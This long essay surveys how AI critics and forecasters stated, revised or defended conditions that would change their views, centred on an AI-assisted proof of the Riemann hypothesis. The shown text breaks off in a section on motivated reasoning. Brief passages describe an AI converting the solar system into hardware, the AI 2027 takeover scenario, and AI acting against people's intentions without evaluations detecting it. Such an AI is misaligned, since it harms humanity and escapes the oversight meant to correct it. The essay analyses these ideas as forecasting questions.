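Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, has published more conditions than any other critic. In March 2022 he wrote an essay suggesting that deep learning might be approaching a wall. He later listed the essay's claims in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, including that scale was not everything, that models would go on inventing facts, and that LLMs would not lead to AGI without a new paradigm. None of these claims has a date or a threshold. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things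 it can already do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that his X profile made a bolder claim, that he had "warned everyone in 2022 that scaling would run out". Continued gains from scaling would count against this bolder claim, but they are compatible with scale not being everything.

Marcus had also published many questions that GPT models got wrong. The blogger Scott Alexander noted in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that later models soon got most of them right, and predicted the same for the flaws of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Marcus accepted that models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. He treats the wrong answers as symptoms of that problem, so correcting them will not convince him, however many are corrected. The LessWrong post accuses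 him of denying abilities that models already have, though one commenter says he admits mistakes if people point them out without attacking him.

He became much more definite in May 2022, after Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 that AI would not be able to do at least three of these in 2029:

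- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on in it
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters, including what the text only implies
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language
- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

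Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was happy with the definition of AGI that Marcus gave in the same essay. Mitchell suggested registering the bet on the site Long Bets. Musk did not reply. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system would have to do all three tasks. Although he added this two years later, it was a fair reading of the original, because his definition had already called for an intelligence that was "flexible and general".

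"Reliably" and "arbitrary" are more of a problem, because a determined critic can always find one failure. Marcus improved the wording of the fifth task in December 2024, after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. By then it was one of ten tasks on a new list, in a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, the two agreed that success on eight of the ten by that date would be strong evidence of generality. To pass the fifth task, a program would now have to correctly convert the proofs in all 20 of a set of papers from different areas of mathematics, but the papers could rely only on results that computer-checked libraries already contained or nearly contained. This made the task clearer and easier, and Marcus agreed to it before any machine had succeeded.

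On 2 September 2026 Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, estimated that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Eleven weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture limits how far the number of primes can be from the standard estimate. For instance, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. The proof consists of around 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The organizations responsible for Lean confirmed it the next day (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

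Hardly anyone had expected it. Just before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a resolution in 2035, and in July they had expected one in the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, cautions that many of them seldom update their forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Neuroskeptic (2026), in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, links to a remark from a month before the announcement in which Terence Tao predicted such a proof "maybe in 2050".

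Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, published two days after the announcement, but argued that it did not mean AGI had arrived. An exceptional mathematician had guided the work for months, and as far as Marcus could tell, current AI could not have done it alone. The work had also depended on Lean and its library, mathlib, which holds over two million lines of mathematics that people have written in checkable form over many years, and medicine and business have nothing similar. Marcus said he had predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help more in mathematics than elsewhere. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, an amazing use of brute force that did not generalize to much else.

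His point about human guidance was partly on record already. The 2024 list required "little or no human involvement" for scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, although the 2022 list did not mention it. It is less clear how much this excuses him. In the statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he steered the work towards a promising setting by combining two ideas from a simpler problem, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Neuroskeptic adds that other AI systems produced serious proofs without human input in the days that followed. If that continues, the need for guidance will have been specific to this project rather than a general limit on what AI can do.

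Marcus's 2024 prediction was correct but easy to make. Optimists also expected the fastest progress in mathematics, for the same reason. A prediction about which field will benefit most is consistent with either a small improvement in mathematics or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so its success does little to favour Marcus's view over theirs. The use of Lean supports his view better. He has argued for decades that neural networks need to work together with systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and Lean is such a system. But Lean only accepts or rejects steps, and Alpöge's statement attributes some of the most surprising ideas to Claude. The comparison with Deep Blue is poor in one respect, because Claude is a general-purpose model and Deep Blue could only play chess.

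Marcus's post does not discuss the task on his own lists that AI has come closest to doing, which is to convert the arguments in 20 published papers from different areas into checkable form. Alpöge and Claude had done this for a new and enormous argument, which looks harder than converting a published one. A single argument does not strictly meet the condition. But under the terms Marcus had agreed with Brundage, judges are to ask what is feasible at a modest cost, even if nobody has tried it, so "approximately zero" has become hard to defend for this task.

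Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was on its way. LeCun was less impressed. According to Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*, he joked that an AI which still cannot drive is a funny sort of superintelligence. He had already used driving as an example in a 2022 paper, where he asked why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice when machines need far more. The paper's point is better than the joke, because driverless taxis have carried passengers in several American cities for years, but their training took far more than 20 hours.

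The proof counts against LeCun's argument about accumulating errors. If one line in a million were wrong and errors could not be corrected, the chance of getting 17 million lines right would be about one in 24 million. But the proof checker, Lean, rejected faulty steps so that Claude could try again. LeCun had said that only a major redesign would solve the problem. He could call the combination of a language model and a checker a redesign, but it is not the kind he has been recommending.

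Other sceptics had committed themselves more firmly than LeCun. In November 2025, Bouchard (2025) put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 0.1% in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*. One reason given was that no LLM had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field, and Bouchard doubted that a millionfold increase in scale would change this. About six months later, in May 2026, an AI produced such an idea when it disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős's. Bouchard's main argument is that LLMs learn far too slowly, and a proof is not direct evidence about that. But if the absence of new ideas made AGI less likely, then by conservation of expected evidence their arrival must make it more likely.

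Some mathematicians did change their minds. Yates, a British mathematician, thinks people will look back on the proof as the moment they realized that AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of mental work. He compares it to move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts took that move for a mistake until it helped AlphaGo win. Yates had not published a probability beforehand, so nobody can say how much his view changed.

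### Whether an unreadable proof counts

Another objection concerns the proof itself. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable, and has to give people understanding. They think proof is special because readers can in principle check it themselves without trusting anyone. Ordinary published proofs contain gaps and small mistakes. Mathematicians have traditionally said that these proofs work anyway because someone could fill in every step, so they came to regard fully formal proofs as the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think that the large number of formal proofs from AI may lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want and settle on a new ideal.

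Alpöge's proof fails their test at present. He released no readable paper, and said in his announcement that one would be more than 250,000 pages long. Marcus repeated the figure to show how inelegant the result was. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called the figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages, which is still far more than anyone will read.

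The demand for understanding is much older than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map, and in 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that nobody could survey the whole argument. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), an essay from April, opens with the mathematician William Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", and not theorems by themselves. So mathematicians who now say they wanted understanding all along have evidence for this. It is harder to justify denying that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, because mathematicians had accepted computer-checked proofs for years, and De Toffoli and Duede themselves call their ideal a new one. The objection also has little to do with how capable AI is.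 Someone who had bet that no machine would find a correct argument for the hypothesis before 2035 would have lost, whether or not people call that argument a proof.

### Who had named it in advance

After the news, Yudkowsky said that over the previous three decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis more often than any other result as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. If he is right, anyone who now dismisses the proof is abandoning a standard that many people shared.

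Some of the best-known writing about AI danger mentions the Riemann hypothesis, but as an example of a harmless-sounding goal, not as a problem whose proof would show that danger was near. Yudkowsky's own *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) describes a "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", in which people ask an AI to solve the problem and it converts the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. A standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credits a similar idea to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it again in *Superintelligence* (2014).

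In 2023 Grace and colleagues also asked their respondents when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. The typical respondent gave AI an even chance of doing so within about 27 years, later than for any other task in the survey. This supports a weaker version of Yudkowsky's claim, that experts had ranked such a proof among the last things AI would do. The weaker claim still makes the result surprising, even if no one called the Riemann hypothesis a canary.

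### Four kinds of response

Some critics concede, some revise their views a little, some dispute that their condition was met, and some add a new condition. Many responses combine these, and Marcus's reply to the Riemann proof contains at least two.

| Response | Example | Was the qualification on record? |
|---|---|---|
| Conceding | Hofstadter on chess, and on AI in general in 2023 | He made none on chess |
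| | Yates on the Riemann proof | He made none |
| Revising a little | Chollet after o3 | Partly: he had asked for adaptation to new tasks, but his criterion for AGI became stricter |
| Disputing that the condition was met | Marcus on human guidance | Yes for major discoveries, from 2024 |
| | De Toffoli and Duede on what a proof is | The value of understanding, yes; the definition, no |
| Adding a condition | Mitchell on giving the right rule | The concern, yes; the measure, no |
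| | LeCun on driving | Yes, in a more exact form |

Most of the qualifications pass this test at least in part, so it is often unfair to accuse these critics of moving the goalposts. But a critic can pass too easily. In the days of GPT-3, the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that bigger models would avoid the blunders Marcus had collected, and added that even if they did, this would not show that they were approaching AGI. Because he said so in advance, nobody can accuse him of changing his standard, but he had also protected his view from the evidence most likely to come in. A qualification made beforehand is much more useful when the critic also says what evidence would count.

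In September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the physicist David Deutsch whether he would change his mind if a future GPT worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain how it had done so and why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch said he would. He can still consistently object if a machine produces the theory without that explanation, but not if it provides both.

Enthusiasts do worse on the same test. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he wrote that it would be superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus complains that Musk simply pushed the date back. Musk also narrowed the claim by leaving out physical work, and he acknowledged neither change. Other enthusiasts announced a standard only after a success, which is as suspect as announcing one only after a failure. Wang believes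 superintelligence is arriving, as Giella (2026) reports in more detail in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, but had not said beforehand that a proof of this kind would show it. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) declares that "the threshold has clearly been crossed" without saying which threshold, though it grants that people still set the agenda and supply the first strategies.

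People can also overreact to a real surprise out of enthusiasm. Within a week of the Riemann news, the chance implied by a prediction market that someone would settle the P versus NP problem before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. (The problem asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.) Mowshowitz, who thinks 5% was too low, still called the jump an overreaction.

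Marcus and Yudkowsky argue about goalposts, but both think that the methods behind the proof work where a machine can check its own results. Yudkowsky expects them to extend to anything "you can definitely test", including making better AI. Marcus thinks such verification is straightforward in mathematics but difficult almost everywhere else. Neither has said how much progress in AI research, or in a field such as biology, would show that he was wrong.

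## What forecasters of AGI and AI danger said would change their minds, and what they did

Anyone who publishes a date for AGI has named something that would count against them, since the date can pass without AGI. The people who expect AGI soon have published the most dates. The best-known are in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, released with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, AI takes over the programming at a leading AI company by early 2027, speeds up the company's research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Two weeks later, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they compared AI to electricity and said they expected its effects on society to take decades. Both groups have since said a good deal about what would count against their views, and they have looked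 for tests together.

### Grading a scenario

The scenario's timing matched Kokotajlo's own median when the group began writing, his co-author Eli Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). By the time the scenario was published, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland and Thomas Larsen, another co-author, both had medians of 2031, according to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by members of both groups in Asterisk (November 2025). An uneventful 2027 would therefore surprise any of them only mildly at most.

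*AI 2027* did make many smaller predictions, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored the first batch in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Their rule is to estimate how fast reality is moving compared with the scenario, then stretch or compress the remaining dates to match. They estimated that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's final acceleration starts 21 months after publication. At the slower pace it would start after 32 months, at the end of 2027 instead of the beginning, and finish in mid-2029. They then delayed the start by about another half a year, to mid-2028, and the finish by about another year, to mid-2030, because they expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

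The 65% is an average of very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the best score rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, well short of the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but almost half of the predictions were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead and reported the lower figure.

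Anyone can apply this rule, and it can move the forecast earlier or later. Its weakness is that it changes only the speed of the scenario, not its path. At 65% of the predicted pace, or even 30%, the scenario still ends in superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo mention that events might be "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they don't say what that would look like.

### Dates that moved later, then earlier

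Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to 2030, Larsen's from 2031 to 2033 and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. Asterisk attributes this partly to events and partly to improvements in the group's forecasting model, which were not news about AI. Modelling errors can have a large effect. For example, coding progress in 2025 ran at 66% of the pace on a graph the group originally shared, but at 104% once they corrected a mistake in the graph.

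The forecast dates moved earlier again in the spring. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main evidence was the *time horizon* measured by METR, a research organization. An AI's time horizon is the length of the programming tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Kokotajlo now thought it was doubling every four months, rather than every 5.5.

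He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months. He may be right, since nobody knows what time horizon would be enough, but he had not said beforehand that an impressive model would make him lower the requirement.

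The 65% grade counted against the scenario, but it was also evidence for earlier dates than Kokotajlo had come to expect, because his median had already moved past the date it implied.

A later revision, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), brought the dates forward only slightly and put actual progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. This grade is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, because it leaves out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the bad miss on software problems, and some computing predictions that had mostly gone well. The group also announced that its forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a late arrival will no longer count against the forecast if governments or companies deliberately slow development. This sensibly separates technology from politics, but some of its forecasters had already been making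 this assumption without saying so clearly, and readers could not tell which kind of date they were getting.

### What would count against slow change

Narayanan answered the question most directly in a 2025 conversation with Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster whose 2020 model of AI progress had put transformative AI at around 2050. He thinks the outside world imposes a speed limit on AI, because systems have to learn from mistakes made in real organizations, where mistakes are expensive. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss several observations that would count against this:

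- AI trained on games or simulations becomes good at open-ended real tasks.
- A small team builds an agent that can reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell.
- AI companies rapidly hand their own systems broad authority over purchasing, money and teams.

He called the second "super convincing", and said the third would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed. Cotra proposed most of these and he accepted them, which is probably a good way to get someone to state conditions. He finds the usual yes-or-no forecasting questions too narrow, and would rather collect many indicators and let people judge which worldview fits them best. That may suit a broad theory better, but the people judging may already favour one side.

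In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan were puzzled that their essay gained readers after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities improve rapidly, so they also wrote that neither a poor model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their theory. This respects conservation of expected evidence, because a disappointing model can't count for the theory if a breakthrough wouldn't count against it. It also means that most AI news is not evidence for or against their central claim, which they describe as almost tautological to those who share it.

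Kapoor and Narayanan make two predictions that someone could test soon. They say AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never optimized people for forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of how well forecasting can be done. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that human ability includes the tools people have mastered, including AI. A fair contest would therefore have to fix in advance which tools the human team may use. Otherwise, every improvement in AI could improve both sides.

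In a footnote, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which it keeps designing better versions of itself. In May 2026, they and colleagues wrote about Google's announcement that its agents had built an operating system for about $900. They criticized Google for publishing neither the code nor the logs, but accepted that there was "mounting evidence" of agents working on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. They did not present this as a reason to revise their theory, and the theory as they describe it did not require them to.

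### Looking for a test that both sides would accept

In July 2025, Larsen and Kapoor attended a two-day workshop where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. According to the joint statement that Asterisk later published, both sides thought AI might beat experts on all the main benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and neither would be very surprised if it still could not reliably book a flight in 2029. They also agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, meaning AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as top people. Slow effects on jobs and growth before then are therefore no evidence for either side.

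The statement contains one clear condition. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade. *AI 2027* rates this as more likely than not. If it hasn't happened by late 2035, that forecast would score at least one bit worse, under the scoring Christiano used, than the forecast of someone who had thought it impossible, and worse still if it was very confident.

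Both groups predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, which already looks doubtful. By August 2026 AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Whether this refutes the prediction depends on whether mathematics counts as science and how independent the discovery has to be. Because both groups made the prediction, its failure would not show which of them understands AI better.

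Sarma and colleagues try to locate the disagreement by looking for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change someone's view on a larger question, and they find three.

The capability crux is whether bigger versions of present systems are enough for AGI. Sarma and colleagues say the best evidence will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both sides expect such models to score better on benchmarks, so the useful evidence is whether they also improve at new kinds of problem, causal reasoning, and long tasks with many steps. If they don't, despite far more computing, the case for a new approach becomes stronger. But nobody has a good test for this. As Cotra pointed out to Narayanan, outsiders cannot measure how well skills transfer to new tasks when they don't know what the model was trained on.

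The diffusion crux, how quickly AGI would transform the economy, is even harder to settle. ChatGPT gained users extremely fast, but the economic statistics the review cites hardly moved. That could mean slow adoption, or the usual delay before a new technology's economic benefits appear, as happened with electricity. People who expect rapid diffusion add that a much more capable AI could remove the obstacles to its own adoption. Sarma and colleagues think settling this may require watching such an AI in use, which would be too late to help forecasters much.

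The takeoff crux is how quickly AI would improve after matching people. The most direct evidence would be the share of AI research that AI does itself. A rising share would make rapid acceleration more plausible, though companies may need more automation just to keep progress at its present pace. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop on this question, doubt that new data will settle it. Some participants saw researchers' use of AI as the start of a self-improving loop, while others saw it as closer to the adoption of spreadsheets, and an increase in use would be consistent with both views.

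The measurements are poor too. *Uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A 2025 trial by METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, though they believed they had become faster. A later METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4 in April 2026. In AI Futures Project's simple model, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a fixed interval, which Kokotajlo estimates is five months. An automated coder arrives when uplift reaches 20. That takes about 21 months starting from his estimate of 2, 13 months from 4, and 44 months from 1.04. So the forecast depends heavily on current uplift, which AI companies could measure today.

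Most of the relevant data belongs to those companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that they track, among other things, how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital. Narayanan would also need access to company data to know whether his condition about AI companies trusting their own systems had been met.

### Ten tasks for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra published an easier and a harder task for AI in each of five areas on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one. She scored these predictions on 13 August, with a lot of help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

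| Area | About 80% likely | August verdict | About 20% likely | August verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon or similar as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win at Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done, but possible by December |
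| Designing games | Make a two-hour story game as good as the worst on sale | Probably done | Make a text game or story game of high quality | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 IMO | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

She concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. That roughly matches her count of about four successes by mid-August, two of them doubtful. Her probabilities imply five by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if they arrive evenly. But with only ten tasks, one extra success could easily be luck. Her median forecast for METR's time horizon is better evidence that she underestimated progress. It was 24 hours for December, and by early March that already seemed too low. A year earlier, by contrast, she had overestimated most benchmark scores.

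Even a careful forecaster can word a condition imprecisely. Cotra was about to count her condition about a mathematics paper as met when people on X objected that AI could find the proofs but could not explain them well enough to publish. She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics when she wrote the condition, but it mentions a paper.

The wedding is also the test Narayanan had called "super convincing". Planned Obsolescence rates it as far from done because an agent that could plan a wedding would make money, and Cotra would have heard of the first wedding planned by one. This is good evidence that no practical agent exists, but Narayanan's condition allowed the agent to be slow and too expensive to sell. Companies have little reason to build an agent like that, so someone would have to run the wedding experiment on purpose. Cotra suspected that AI could perhaps already organize the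 birthday party if someone were willing to spend more effort and money than the party was worth.

In January she had also given a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and a 5% chance that one system would outdo the best human expert in every field. In August she wrote that she did not necessarily think she should "mechanically increase" such figures. She had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. That is a fair reason to give them less weight, but it would have been more convincing in January. The approaching deadline is another reason not to raise the figures automatically. If she had spread the 10% evenly over the year, seven months without such automation would have cut it to about 4%. She presumably put more of it towards the end of the year, which makes the cut smaller, but faster progress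 still had to offset that cut before the figure could rise.

### Tasks, figures and non-events

Nearly all these conditions fall into three kinds: AI does a task, an economic figure reaches some level, or something fails to happen by a date. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* collects dozens of forecasts by named people, which add further examples.

| Kind | Condition or forecast | When someone could judge it |
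|---|---|---|
| Task | AI solves the hardest problem of the 2026 IMO | July 2026 |
| | An agent reliably plans a wedding | Whenever someone runs the test |
| Economic figure | The leading AI company reaches $55 billion in annualized revenue in 2026 (*AI 2027*) | Early 2027 |
| | US economic growth exceeds 15% in some year up to 2029 | 2030 |
| Non-event | No strong AGI within a decade of the joint statement | Late 2035 |
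| | AI still does not outdo people at every job | Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to last at least 50 years |

Tasks are the quickest to judge, especially when an exam or contest already exists and somebody else marks it. Cotra noted that they also suit AI best. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* makes a similar complaint, that people test AI only on neatly packaged, objective tasks because those are easiest to mark. The wedding is not that kind of task, which makes it more informative than the olympiad problem but also harder to judge.

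Economic figures are closer to what people care about, and companies publish some of them every quarter, but an exact number can still measure the wrong thing. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor marks this false "in the relevant sense", because counting lines of code would miss the point. Amodei could reasonably reply that he had not said which sense he meant. Figures for the whole economy change late. According to *AI 2027*, someone who waited for 15% growth before taking its scenario seriously would be waiting until after the decisive events.

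It is clear when an event has not happened by a deadline, but this is informative only if the forecaster had thought the event likely. Almost everyone expects US growth to stay below 15%, so another year of ordinary growth does little to show whose views are right. Grading by deadline also counts a forecast that narrowly misses the same as one that misses badly. One forecaster in Taylor's collection gave a 60% chance that a particular series of OpenAI models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, and Taylor marks the forecast false. But within eleven months of the deadline Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. The forecast was therefore much closer to the truth than that of the typical researcher surveyed in 2023, who had expected such a result to take decades. Lifland and Kokotajlo's method of grading by pace avoids this problem,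 which is a good reason to use it despite its blind spot.

### Why catastrophe offers so few tests

Almost all forecasts of catastrophe concern the third kind of condition, and under the most common estimates, survival is very weak evidence about who is right. Suppose one person gives a 25% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 5%, and each spreads the risk evenly over the years. Ten years of survival would favour the optimist by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.03. Cotra gave a 0.5% chance that people would irrecoverably lose control of AI during 2026. If people keep control, her forecast will look no better than a forecast of zero.

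Confident short-term forecasts are the exception. Taylor quotes Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, agreeing in 2025 that there was a strong chance everyone would be effectively dead within six years. If people are alive and well in 2031, that will count heavily against his forecast. But most people who fear catastrophe tie it to the arrival of AI much more capable than people, and survival before then is little evidence of what will happen afterwards.

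Bad behaviour by today's systems also doesn't separate the two camps very well. In the Asterisk statement, both agree that AI will continue to be misaligned, meaning it will act against people's intentions, often without evaluations detecting it. They disagree about whether other safeguards would be enough once AI surpasses people, which nobody can observe yet.

Narayanan gave more modest conditions for particular dangers. Cotra asked him to imagine a randomized trial showing that AI could talk ordinary high-school students through making smallpox. He said he would prefer to control the materials, but when pressed he agreed that he could see a case for some kind of pause if the evidence was compelling and the pause would keep the capability from attackers. He also said that a shift in the balance of cybersecurity towards attackers would help convince him that some level of capability is too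 dangerous to build. He did not say how large the shift would have to be, and wanted someone to develop a way of measuring it.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning. In 2023 both began warning that AI might escape human control, and neither seems to have said in advance what would persuade him.

Hinton left Google that May and told the *New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, but no longer thought so. He soon began speaking of 5 to 20 years. His timeline was the main change. In a 2015 *New Yorker* article he had put such machines no earlier than 2070, but had already remarked that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. Given that belief, expecting the machines decades sooner gave him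 good reason to worry.

He gave two main reasons for the change. The first was that language models had become surprisingly capable. Google's PaLM, for example, could explain why a joke was funny, which he later recalled having long regarded as a sign of real understanding. That recollection is weaker evidence than a condition published beforehand, and it was about understanding rather than danger. The second was the argument that many copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then share everything they learn by copying their connection strengths, which brains cannot do. Engineers had known this for decades, but the success of the new models made him see its importance. It is hard to see how he could have listed that beforehand as an observable event.

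Bengio told *MIT Technology Review* in 2016 that some people were grossly overestimating the progress of AI. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He wrote afterwards that he would probably not have signed it a year earlier, and noted that machines could now pass for people in conversation. Alan Turing had proposed that test in 1950, but Bengio does not appear to have said beforehand that a machine passing it would make him afraid. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, and now thought 5 to 20 years more likely. He also wrote that he had known the arguments about danger for years but had kept them at a distance, partly because it is unpleasant to think that your own work could be harmful.

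So people can change their minds without making a public commitment. Less famous researchers changed their views too. Sarma and colleagues note that the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, though the two surveys did not question exactly the same people.

Without a commitment made in advance, there is no way to judge a change of mind. LeCun saw the same models as Hinton and Bengio and remained unworried. None of the three had said how much a system like GPT-4 should count for, so the record doesn't show whether Hinton and Bengio overreacted or LeCun reacted too little. The new forecasts won't settle this soon either, because a range of 5 to 20 years from 2023 runs from 2028 to 2043.

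## Why scientists keep a view when the evidence turns

In an experiment, psychologists can choose the evidence, show it to people with opposite views, and record what those people thought beforehand. This lets them study reactions to evidence more closely than anyone could with LeCun, Hinton and Bengio. Early experiments suggested that people, including scientists, hardly change their minds when they see unwelcome results. Later, larger experiments suggest that most people do adjust their views in the right direction, but often not far enough.

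### How motivated reasoning works

*Motivated reasoning* is weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. In a 1990 review of the research, Ziva Kunda pointed out that people also want to see themselves as reasonable, so they believe what they like only when they can make a respectable case for it. The bias usually affects how they build that case, and they rarely refuse outright to look at the facts.

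Holding on to a view can begin with choosing what to read. In 2009 William Hart and colleagues pooled 91 studies, with nearly 8,000 participants, that had offered people a choice of material. People picked something that agreed with them about two-thirds of the time. Scientists can also favor their own views more subtly, by no longer looking for mistakes once a result comes out as expected. The physicist Richard Feynman used to tell students about Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge, which was slightly too low. Later measurements rose gradually to the right value over years. Feynman explained that physicists who got a figure well above Millikan's searched for an error until they found one, while those who got a figure close to his searched less hard.

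The best-known experiment on this uneven scrutiny is reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979). They chose 24 Stanford students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two studies, one concluding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. The researchers had invented both studies, and swapped their methods so that neither conclusion always came with the better one. The online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020) reprints the students' ratings of how convincing each study was, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the pro-deterrence study 1.4 and the anti-deterrence study −1.8. Opponents gave the pro-deterrence study −2.1 and the anti-deterrence study 0.1.

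The students read each study in two stages. After reading a card that gave only the result, both camps reported shifting slightly towards it. They then read the details, some criticisms and the investigators' replies, and the shift towards unwelcome results reversed. Opponents said the pro-deterrence study had left them more opposed to the death penalty, and supporters said the anti-deterrence study had left them more in favour. After both studies, each camp said its views had become more extreme, by about one and a half points. Lord and his colleagues called this *attitude polarization*.

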